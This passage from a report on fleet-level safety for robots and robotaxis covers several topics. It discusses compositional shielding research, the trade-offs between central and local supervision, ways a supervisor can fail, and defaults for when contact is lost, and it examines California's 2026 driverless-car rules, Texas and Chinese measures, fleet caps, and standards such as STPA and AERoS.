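The shield is hard to compute because the number of combined positions grows quickly as robots are added. If each robot can be in 100 positions, two robots have 10,000 combinations and five have ten billion. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build a centralised shield for more than two agents on their grid maps. Their factored shields divide the map into blocks, each with its own shield. An agent crosses from one block to the next only if both shields allow it, and otherwise waits. With four agents and no shields, one learning method caused 207 collisions in one test and 14,419 in another during 20,000 training episodes, while with factored shields there were none. Waiting at borders can reduce performance, though. On one of the two-agent maps, the average reward with factored shields was about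 half that with the centralised shield.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, object that factored shields save computation only if few agents interact. They gave each car in a line its own shield, which prevents the car from hitting the one in front and relies on the car behind having the same protection. For three cars, they stopped computing a centralised shield after 12 hours, with less than 3% done. When they cut the maximum permitted gap between cars from 200 m to 50 m, the centralised shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took three seconds. A single-car shield for the full 200 m took 6.5 seconds, and they reused it throughout a line of ten cars.

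The other test was closer to a shared-resource problem. Ten chemical tanks supply one another, and a tank near the end of the network is guaranteed not to run dry only if the tanks before it have the same guarantee. Computing all the shields took less than a second. The method requires these dependencies to run in one direction, and people have to write the guarantees.

Separate shields can forbid too much. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a two-agent example that corresponds to two carriers outside a narrow corridor, where either may enter but not both. A centralised shield can let either one in, whereas separate shields that assume nothing about the other carrier must keep both out. The remedy is a contract that guarantees one carrier will stay out, so the other may enter. The paper's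 program checks all the guarantees together, so two robots can rely on each other's guarantees, which the one-directional method does not allow. But for a limit of 5 robots out of 100, such guarantees waste capacity as fixed shares do, unless the contract includes a rule for taking turns.

Many shields also assume that someone knows the state of the whole system. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead gives each robot a list of every state the system could be in, given what that robot has observed, and permits actions based on that list. The robots do not need to exchange messages, but a robot that has observed little has a long list.

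Most of these experiments concern collisions, which depend on exact positions, whereas a limit on the number of cars in a street needs only a count. There are far too many ways to distribute 800 cars among 100 streets to list them all, but the supervisor needs only 100 totals, one per street. The amount of computation needed is therefore a strong argument against central collision avoidance but a weak one against central limits on numbers, power or weight.

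### Central supervision or local coordination

Supporters of central supervision can point out that it permits more safe combinations and can count things no single robot can observe. Supporters of local coordination reply that robots must keep working when the network fails, and that one central program can stop them all.

In *Federated Single-Agent Robotics*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose that each robot keep its own controller, rules and right to refuse a request, while a fleet layer handles cooperation. When something fails, the robot first tries to recover by itself, then asks another robot for help. If that doesn't work, the fleet layer tries to reassign the task, and finally a person decides. In one test, a transport robot with a failing gripper made two attempts in 30 seconds and found no other robot that could do the job, and the problem went through every stage to the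 human supervisor. If the fleet layer is unavailable, the robots can continue alone.

In simulations with four robots, this layered design completed 93% of tasks and a central controller completed 94%. The layered design resolved 89% of failures without the fleet layer or a person, compared with 51% for the central controller, and called on a person in 14% of runs, compared with 32%. With 16 robots, it completed 88% of tasks and the central controller 81%. The central controller reassigned tasks faster. These figures are weak evidence for real fleets, because the simulation lost no messages and Qin and colleagues wrote the competing controller themselves, which they call the study's most important limitation. Removing the fleet layer's shared list of robots' abilities cut task success from 95% to 46%, so robots that can continue alone may not achieve much.

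Having robots try to recover on their own before calling the fleet layer is a poor fit for fleet-level hazards. A car that has stopped safely may not call the fleet layer, even if 99 others have stopped nearby. The design also lets a robot finish a task after the fleet layer withdraws its permission. A supervisor for blocked streets has to track the total number of stopped cars continuously and be able to act before any robot reports a failure. Collision avoidance can remain on the robots, where a lost message does the least harm.

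### How the supervisor itself can fail

A supervisor can become a common cause of failure across the fleet. On 28 August 2023, the British air traffic service NATS received a flight plan in which two distant places had the same code. The processing software could not interpret the route and shut down to avoid passing wrong data to controllers. The backup used the same logic and shut down too. Staff had to enter flight plans by hand and restrict traffic, which disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people.

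*GURU* reports that the main common-cause concern in nuclear plants with digital controls is software faults shared by identical copies, and that the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the same point about learned components. A backup supervisor therefore needs different software, preferably from another team.

Even a well-designed supervisor adds some risk. In the earlier example, a shared trigger had a 0.1% chance each day of stopping all 800 robots. A supervisor with an equal chance of wrongly halting the fleet would roughly double the daily risk of a fleet-wide stop. Its designers can limit the damage by restricting each halt order to part of the fleet.

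False commands may come from an attacker or from an authorised person who makes a mistake. The FAA has tested signed messages between drone traffic services, according to Unmanned Airspace, a news site on drone traffic management. A signature shows who sent an order but not whether the order makes sense. In the unconfirmed account of the Wuhan stoppage, the engineers had real access to the cars, so requiring a second person to approve any order that halts more than ten cars would have helped. Messages that lift a restriction need at least as much protection, since a false all-clear could send fifty cars into a street that firefighters had closed.

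Stale data is hard to avoid. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s can travel 45 m in the 30 seconds that VDA 5050 allows between status reports. A cautious supervisor has to count the robot in every corridor it could have reached, so one robot may take up places in several corridors at once. Xue and colleagues assumed in their drone analysis that warnings about stray drones arrive instantly, and recommend further work on the effect of delays.

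Operators can also disagree about what is in a shared space. The American drone system prevents some disagreements with a shared index, which accepts a new plan only if the supplier proves that it has the latest version of every relevant nearby plan. If two suppliers file overlapping plans at the same time, the index refuses one, and that supplier has to check again. A similar rule would have stopped the four robots that read the same total before adding their pallets to the storeroom floor.

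The index is less helpful when a supplier stops answering, because the others cannot tell whether its drones are still flying. The FAA's *UFT Final Report* names "availability arbitration", the procedure for deciding that a supplier is out of service, as a gap that needs more work. On a shared site, the simplest rule would be to use the higher count whenever two operators disagree, but an operator could then exaggerate its numbers to keep a competitor out.

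### What robots should do when contact is lost

Suppose two companies share a district with a limit of 60 cars. Each has 30 places, all in use, when both lose contact with the supervisor. The table compares three defaults. In the last row, each company's allowance shrinks by two places a minute.

| Default | Cars after 5 minutes | Cars after 15 minutes | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 60, all standing | 60, all standing | Blocked streets |
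| Continue with the last allowance | 60, moving | 60, moving | No response to a new emergency |
| Continue with a shrinking allowance | 40 | 0 | No service after 15 minutes |

Stopping blocks the streets, just as it blocks a corridor when a lease expires inside it. Continuing works for a while, as long as each company keeps to its own 30 places. If each treated the other's places as free, the total could reach 120. Continuing also means that nobody can lower the limit if a fire breaks out.

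The shrinking allowance works like a set of leases that expire one after another. A one-minute interruption removes only four places, and most passengers can finish their trips. To keep some service, the supervisor could guarantee each company five places that never expire, which would leave ten cars in the district. If the supervisor covers ten such districts, up to 600 cars will leave within 15 minutes, so the operators have to reserve parking for them in advance.

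No single default suits every robot that loses contact with the supervisor. A robot outside a restricted area should not enter it. A robot carrying a patient should continue to a place where staff can take over, and a drone can hover only until its battery runs low. Designers therefore have to choose a default for each place and task, and should test it by deliberately cutting off the supervisor.

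### Who gets to see the data

Operators object that a supervisor would reveal where their customers are and how many vehicles they run. Waymo already claims confidentiality for its stoppage reports. The American drone system partly avoids this problem because its shared index records only which supplier has a plan in an area. Suppliers exchange the details when their plans might conflict. The drone operators also signed a commitment to share data, according to the FAA's *Listening Session Industry*. Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP* describes a governance agreement based on an industry template.

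A supervisor of robotaxis would need the number of cars in each street and the expected arrivals, but no names or full routes. But if two companies share a street with 60 places and the supervisor announces that ten are free, a company with 30 cars there can work out that its competitor has 20. With only two companies, the supervisor would do better to answer yes or no to each request. A dishonest company could still report too few cars, so the supervisor needs some counts of its own, from cameras or spot checks.

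Airlines once had a similar reason to hide information. In the United States, an airline that reported a delay or cancellation when landing slots were scarce could lose its slot. Since 1998, the FAA has allocated slots by the original schedule, so an airline can report a cancellation and use the slot for another of its flights. Robotaxi companies might report more honestly under a similar rule, although they have no fixed timetable and could inflate their forecasts to get more places.

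The public also has an interest in the data, because outsiders cannot judge a supervisor that keeps all its counts and orders secret. Publishing each district's totals after a few weeks would reveal little of commercial value and would show how often the limits had failed.

Drone companies had a strong reason to accept these arrangements. Unmanned Airspace reports that the FAA expects service suppliers at the North Texas site to use the shared standard for exchanging plans and monitoring flights. Robotaxi companies can already operate without sharing such data with competitors, so they have little reason to join a common supervisor unless a regulator requires it.

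## What laws, permits and standards require of a fleet

A rule for robots can apply to one machine, to the company that operates it, or to the whole fleet. Most existing rules apply to the machine or the company. A few recent robotaxi rules restrict a whole fleet, and only these can keep robotaxis from crowding a street when each car is behaving correctly.

| What the rule applies to | Examples | Effect on a street full of stopped robots |
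|---|---|---|
| One machine | Force limits, a safe stop, traffic violations | None, if each robot stopped correctly |
| The operator | A staffed hotline, recovery crews, incident reports | Faster clearance |
| The fleet | Orders to leave an area, a ban from a type of road, a cap on numbers | Fewer robots there to begin with |

California has the most detailed rules for driverless cars, and they include all three types. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. According to the law firm Covington, these do not change the Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for passenger services.

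To get a permit for commercial service, a company must test its cars for at least 100,000 miles and submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. It must apply again before it changes any of seven things, including the area, the types of road, the hours and the model of car. Fleet size is not one of the seven, so a company with permission for a city can go from 100 cars to 1,000 without a new application to the DMV, even though requests for help that are harmless in a small fleet can cause a traffic jam in a larger one.

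### Thirty seconds to answer, two minutes to give the order

Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to certify that emergency crews can reach them on a dedicated phone line. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules, requires calls to be "picked up within 30 seconds by remote operations support personnel". These staff must be able to immobilise the car, make it move as the crew directs, or let the crew move it. Crews standing beside a car must also be able to reach staff through its intercom within 30 seconds.

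The underlying statute, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the person who answers to have situational awareness of "all autonomous vehicles on public roads". The DMV's text mentions only "the autonomous vehicle", and someone who sees only one car may not notice that three others are blocking it.

The 30-second limit applies to answering the phone, not to moving the car. During the San Francisco blackout, dispatchers spent most of their calls to Waymo on hold. The rule should remove most of that waiting, but a faster answer won't by itself move a car that is stuck in traffic.

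The second rule applies to the whole fleet. When an emergency official sends a company an "emergency geofencing message", the company has two minutes to tell its cars to get out of the area named in the message or to stay away from it. The rule sets no deadline for the cars to leave.

California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), makes the rule sound stricter. It says that cars already in the zone "must exit", that no others may enter, and that violations can lead to the permit being restricted or suspended. An earlier draft was closer to this, because it prohibited driverless cars from operating in the area until the agency allowed them back. The DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) shows the changed wording, and its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that stakeholders had objected that the draft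 went beyond the statute. A company that orders its cars out on time has therefore probably met the rule even if some don't get out.

### How the order reaches the cars

An order to clear an area takes five steps:

1. An emergency official notifies the company that they want to send such messages. The company has 30 business days to supply what they need to begin.
2. In an emergency, the official identifies the place by address, junction or coordinates and sets an initial duration.
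3. The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes.
4. Each car that receives the direction drives out or plans a route around the area.
5. The restriction ends when the time runs out, unless an official extends it.

The first step makes the system voluntary for cities, and Assemblymember Ting's office (2024), which introduced the law, called it "opt-in". An official who gave notice on the first possible day, 1 July 2026, might have had to wait until mid-August, so the new channel may not have existed when robotaxis jammed San Francisco on 4 July.

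Before the new rule, San Francisco sent companies less formal "avoid the area" messages. During the blackout, it sent one at 5:32 p.m., when firefighters set out for Chinatown, and they arrived at 5:36, according to SFMTA. Under the new rule, Waymo would have had to direct its cars by 5:34. A car driving at 20 km/h could cover about 670 m in the two minutes before the firefighters arrived, enough to clear a few blocks, but a car waiting for a remote assistant or blocked by other cars wouldn't move.

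The message has to specify an area but not a route out of it, so if 30 cars leave by the shortest route, they may meet the fire engines on the same street. Another weakness is that the restriction ends automatically, so officials who are busy with a fire have to remember to extend it. Letting it run until somebody lifts it would be safer in an emergency, but a forgotten order could then close a street to robotaxis for days.

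Officials also can't use these messages for every crowded evening, because the statute defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence". The Fleet Week boundary of October 2026 was planned, so it does not fit that definition.

No city, company or state agency appears to have published an example of an order sent under the new rule since July 2026, or a measurement of how quickly the cars left. From July 2028, companies will have to acknowledge each message within two minutes. This will confirm that the message arrived, but officials will still need to check the street to see whether the cars have left.

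### A restriction for a fault that every car shares

The DMV's 2018 rules allowed it only to suspend or revoke a company's permit, according to *SB 1246* (2026), a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Transportation. The new rules also let it reduce the number of cars in an area, restrict the hours, types of road or weather in which they drive, or require a person in the car. The DMV can now supervise fleets much better, because a regulator that can only shut down a whole service will hesitate to act over one crowded district.

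It can impose a restriction immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", which the January draft of the rules defined as a condition substantially likely to cause severe injury before an investigation could finish. The company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction applies in the meantime.

The DMV used this power against Waymo in November 2026. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on another freeway (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. Waymo said that the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions.

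This was a common-cause fault, and Waymo had already tried to correct it. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June after similar incidents in the spring. The DMV said that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action. The ban will remain until Waymo shows that its new corrections work.

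Capping the number of cars would have been a poor remedy here, because each remaining car would still have misread the closures. Banning the fleet from freeways removes the danger to construction workers there without affecting service on city streets. After the state's order, Waymo also stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets on the same day.

By contrast, no restriction on the number of cars in an area appears to be public yet. The definition of an imminent hazard is based on severe injury, so a jam that holds up an ambulance might count, but a street full of empty, stationary cars would be harder to include.

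### California's definition of a fleet-wide failure

California has also passed a law that comes close to defining a common-cause failure. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) covers an event that arises from "shared software, communications, navigation, or a shared operational system". The event must immobilise a substantial number of one company's cars in a city or county, make them unable to drive safely, or be likely to do either.

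When such a failure may create a traffic hazard or impede emergency crews, the company must immediately tell the affected cities, including their emergency dispatchers, where its cars are and what state they are in. It must also send technicians to cars it cannot recover remotely. This fills a gap in existing law, which did not require companies to help at the scene, as the cities' lobbyist Conklin (2026) pointed out in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*.

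The definition fits the Wuhan stoppage well, but it doesn't fit crowding. Fifty working cars crowded into a dead end have not failed under the definition, unless a court decides that the dispatch software that sent them there is a shared operational system that left them unable to drive. The law also doesn't define "substantial number".

The most disputed part of the bill was staffing. The first version required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three cars, according to Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, which opposed such fixed mandates. By June, the bill required one for every five. At that ratio, Waymo would have needed 600 people if all 3,000 of its cars had been on the road, and it had about 70 on duty.

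The Assembly Committee on Transportation cited a study by Bogg and Birrell that found people supervise best when they watch five vehicles. Participants tended to intervene unnecessarily with three, and could manage nine for short periods. They monitored their vehicles continuously, but Waymo's assistants watch no particular car and only answer requests, so the number of requests per minute matters more for them than the number of cars.

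Instead of setting a ratio, the final law requires a company to have enough communications capacity for the "maximum number of concurrent remote assistance or teleoperation sessions" that its own planning identifies, and enough staff to respond immediately to every request. The maximum number of sessions is the right quantity to regulate, but it depends on which day the company plans for. In the earlier queueing example, 829 cars needed about 108 assistants during a blackout and would need about eight on a normal day. The law also excuses slow responses when wider telecommunications failures outside the company's control cut off its cars, which could easily happen in a blackout.

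Cities and counties can sue the company for up to $5,000 each time it fails to notify them or send technicians. A car that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician can cost the company up to $10,000. A hundred such cars could cost up to $1 million, but only if officials had made those requests during the emergency.

### Texas and China

Texas started with much lighter rules. Its 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, requires companies to get state authorisation before running a commercial driverless service. The rules that followed in 2026, after robotaxis had blocked first responders, cover licensing, emergency response plans and closer oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

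These requirements fall mostly on the operator. Texas can restrict or withdraw an authorisation, but its law sets no cap on fleet size. It also bars cities from making their own rules for driverless cars, so a fire chief there can consult a response plan but has no two-minute rule like California's.

A few weeks after the Wuhan stoppage, China suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide. This stopped companies from adding cars, starting new tests or entering more cities (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, citing Bloomberg). The suspension applied to every company, although the stoppage had affected only one.

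A freeze on growth makes sense when nobody knows whether other fleets have the same weakness, but it doesn't affect cars that already have permits, and a hundred of those were enough to block Wuhan's ring roads. Regulators had begun to issue permits again by late July 2026 without publishing the cause, so outsiders can't tell whether companies must now meet any new condition that would prevent a repeat.

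### Caps on the number of vehicles

A few permits and proposals contain actual numbers.

| Rule | Limit | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise in San Francisco, August 2023 | 50 by day, 150 at night | Driverless cars in operation |
| Waymo's first test permit in New York City, 2025 | 8 | Test cars with a specialist on board |
| US proposal for long-range delivery drones, 2025 | 100 under a permit | Active drones of one operator |

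California's DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. Cruise agreed, though the DMV could not have ordered the reduction because it then had no formal power short of suspension. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits two months later, after a car dragged a pedestrian.

The lower limit would not have prevented Cruise's jam in North Beach a week before the cut, because only about ten cars caused it, a fifth of the number still allowed by day. A cap on the whole fleet limits how many cars one fault can stop, but preventing crowding would require a cap for each district, which the DMV's new power to cut numbers by area allows.

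The proposed American rule for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight would set requirements by fleet size. A delivery company could operate up to 100 active drones under a simple permit. A larger fleet would need a certificate, which requires a formal safety management system and closer supervision by the aviation regulator. For several other uses, such as farming and surveying, the permit would cover up to 25 drones. The rule is not final, so these numbers may change.

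Fleet tiers let a company grow as long as it accepts more duties, which seems fairer than a fixed cap. But the proposal counts each operator's drones separately, so three companies could each fly 100 drones over the same town without any of them needing a certificate, even though the combined traffic would equal that of a 300-drone fleet.

### Do any standards certify a fleet?

The main requirements for robots in buildings come from voluntary industry standards, which customers and insurers often demand. Four are relevant here, and none leads to a certificate for a fleet.

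ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the workstations around them. A robot cell may contain several robots, so the installer has to consider how they interact, but the cell is a defined space with known equipment. The standard's emergency provisions include moving a robot's arm without power, which helps free a trapped person but doesn't keep an escape route open.

ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks, including many of the carriers used in warehouses. Its definition of a truck system includes control equipment separate from the truck, so a fleet manager can fall within it. The standard also requires the site owner to prepare the areas where trucks drive. A truck's path should normally have 0.5 m of clearance on each side, so that the truck doesn't crush a person standing beside it against a wall. This clearance protects against one passing truck, but it is less than half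 the 1.2 m that staff need to get a hospital bed past two stopped carriers.

ANSI/A3 R15.08, the American standard for industrial mobile robots, comes closest to regulating a fleet. Its second part, published in 2023, requires companies that install a robot or a fleet at a site to assess the risks of the whole application. A careful installer could use it to identify blocked exits and limit the number of robots in a corridor. The standard leaves that number to the assessment, so an installer who overlooks the problem may still complete every step.

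UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products such as robotaxis, lists topics that the safety argument must address but sets no pass mark. Those topics include the vehicle's supporting systems and its operation over time, so a company could cover shared failures and overloaded assistants. But an argument that each car is acceptably safe can be complete without addressing the hazard of a hundred stopped cars. According to Covington, some companies objected that California's own safety-case requirement goes further than UL 4600's definition, and the DMV rejected the objection. California's definition still concerns the risk from the driving system, not from the number of cars.

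Fire-safety rules may be the most useful rules for robots in buildings, although they were not written for robots. American workplace law requires exit routes to be unobstructed and forbids employers to place equipment in them, even temporarily. Because the law applies to the route rather than to each robot, it covers any number of robots from any number of manufacturers. It is unclear whether a delivery robot driving through counts as equipment "placed" there, but the case is much clearer for a robot that has stopped there after an alarm.

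### Two ways to check joint behaviour

To show that a whole fleet is safe, an operator needs a method that covers more than individual machines. One such method is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It treats accidents as failures of control, so an analyst looks for harmful commands as well as broken parts.

The analysis has four steps. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information they receive. The third step is to ask how each command could be unsafe, and the fourth is to ask why somebody might give it anyway.

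Take the hospital corridor from the first section. The loss is that people cannot escape from a fire, and the hazard is a clear width below 1.2 m. The fire alarm informs the fleet manager, which commands the carriers and receives their positions. Its command "stop all carriers" can be unsafe in four ways:

- The fleet manager doesn't send it, and the carriers keep driving through the crowd.
- It sends the command while two carriers are passing each other, which leaves only 0.8 m between them.
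- It sends the command too late, when people already surround the carriers.
- It cancels the command too early, and the carriers set off while people are still leaving.

The last step is to look for causes. For example, the fleet manager may be using positions that are 30 seconds old, so it could treat the corridor as empty. A search for faulty parts would miss this because nothing has broken. This step leads to a new requirement, such as sending carriers out of escape corridors before they stop.

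STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) works well for fleet-level hazards because one diagram can include people, software and several companies. But it gives no probabilities, and it finds only the causes of hazards that the analyst has listed. If the analyst lists only collisions, the analysis will miss cases where robots leave too little clear width for people to pass.

The second method, AERoS, is for robot swarms, groups of robots that coordinate through local rules without a central controller. Abeywickrama and colleagues published it in 2023, adapting an earlier process for checking machine-learning components. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, developing the swarm's behaviour, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence for a safety case, and engineers return to an earlier stage if a later one fails.

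Its worked example is a cloakroom where a swarm stores and returns people's jackets. The requirements apply to the group, such as a cap on the share of robots standing still away from the delivery point. The standards above have no fleet-level limit like this. But the cap also needs to cover where robots stand still, because if a tenth of 50 robots may stand still, all five could be in the same doorway.

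AERoS assumes that one team designs the behaviour of the whole swarm. On a site with robots from three manufacturers, somebody would have to write requirements covering all the robots and obtain the data to check those requirements. None of the rules described here requires either method.

### Should duties grow with the fleet?

San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's driverless fleet. Companies would have to consult local agencies on the plans, test them in tabletop exercises and, on request, on the road, and update them as the fleet or its territory grows. SFMTA argues that these steps must be compulsory because companies cooperate best when a decision on their permit is pending.

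Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's rulemaking. It said its cars had handled the vast majority of dark traffic signals and that it had already made two improvements. It also has incident managers on duty around the clock, who can call on more than 100 specialists. The industry's trade association made a related argument against the staffing bill, saying lawmakers should first see how the DMV's new rules work.

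Both arguments have some merit. Waymo fixed the specific problem within weeks, faster than any regulator could have written a rule about dark signals, and such a rule would not have helped on 4 July, when crowds and empty batteries caused the next jam. But that jam is also the best argument against Waymo's position, because it showed that fixing one cause does not prepare a large fleet for another. San Francisco's proposal for plans and exercises would help with both kinds of jam.

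The harm from stopped cars can rise suddenly as a fleet grows, as in the earlier models of remote assistance and blocked streets. Making duties grow in proportion to the fleet, as the city wants, is therefore probably too simple. A company with 1,000 cars may need much more than ten times the preparation of one with 100. The new law moves in this direction, because the DMV's guidelines on how fast technicians must arrive have to consider a fleet's size and concentration and whether it can handle several incidents at once.

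The dispute about data is also only partly settled. San Francisco asked for the number, duration and location of stoppages to be made public, and warned that confidentiality disputes could otherwise last for years, as they have with ride-hailing companies. Waymo still claims confidentiality for its regular reports. From July 2028, companies must give the DMV quarterly records of immobilised cars, obstructions and fleet-wide failures, and the DMV must publish summary statistics for each company.

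A quarterly summary could hide the worst days. The 1,593 stops on 20 December, for example, average fewer than 18 a day over three months. Planners would need the figures for the worst hour and the locations of the stopped cars to know which streets a fleet might block.
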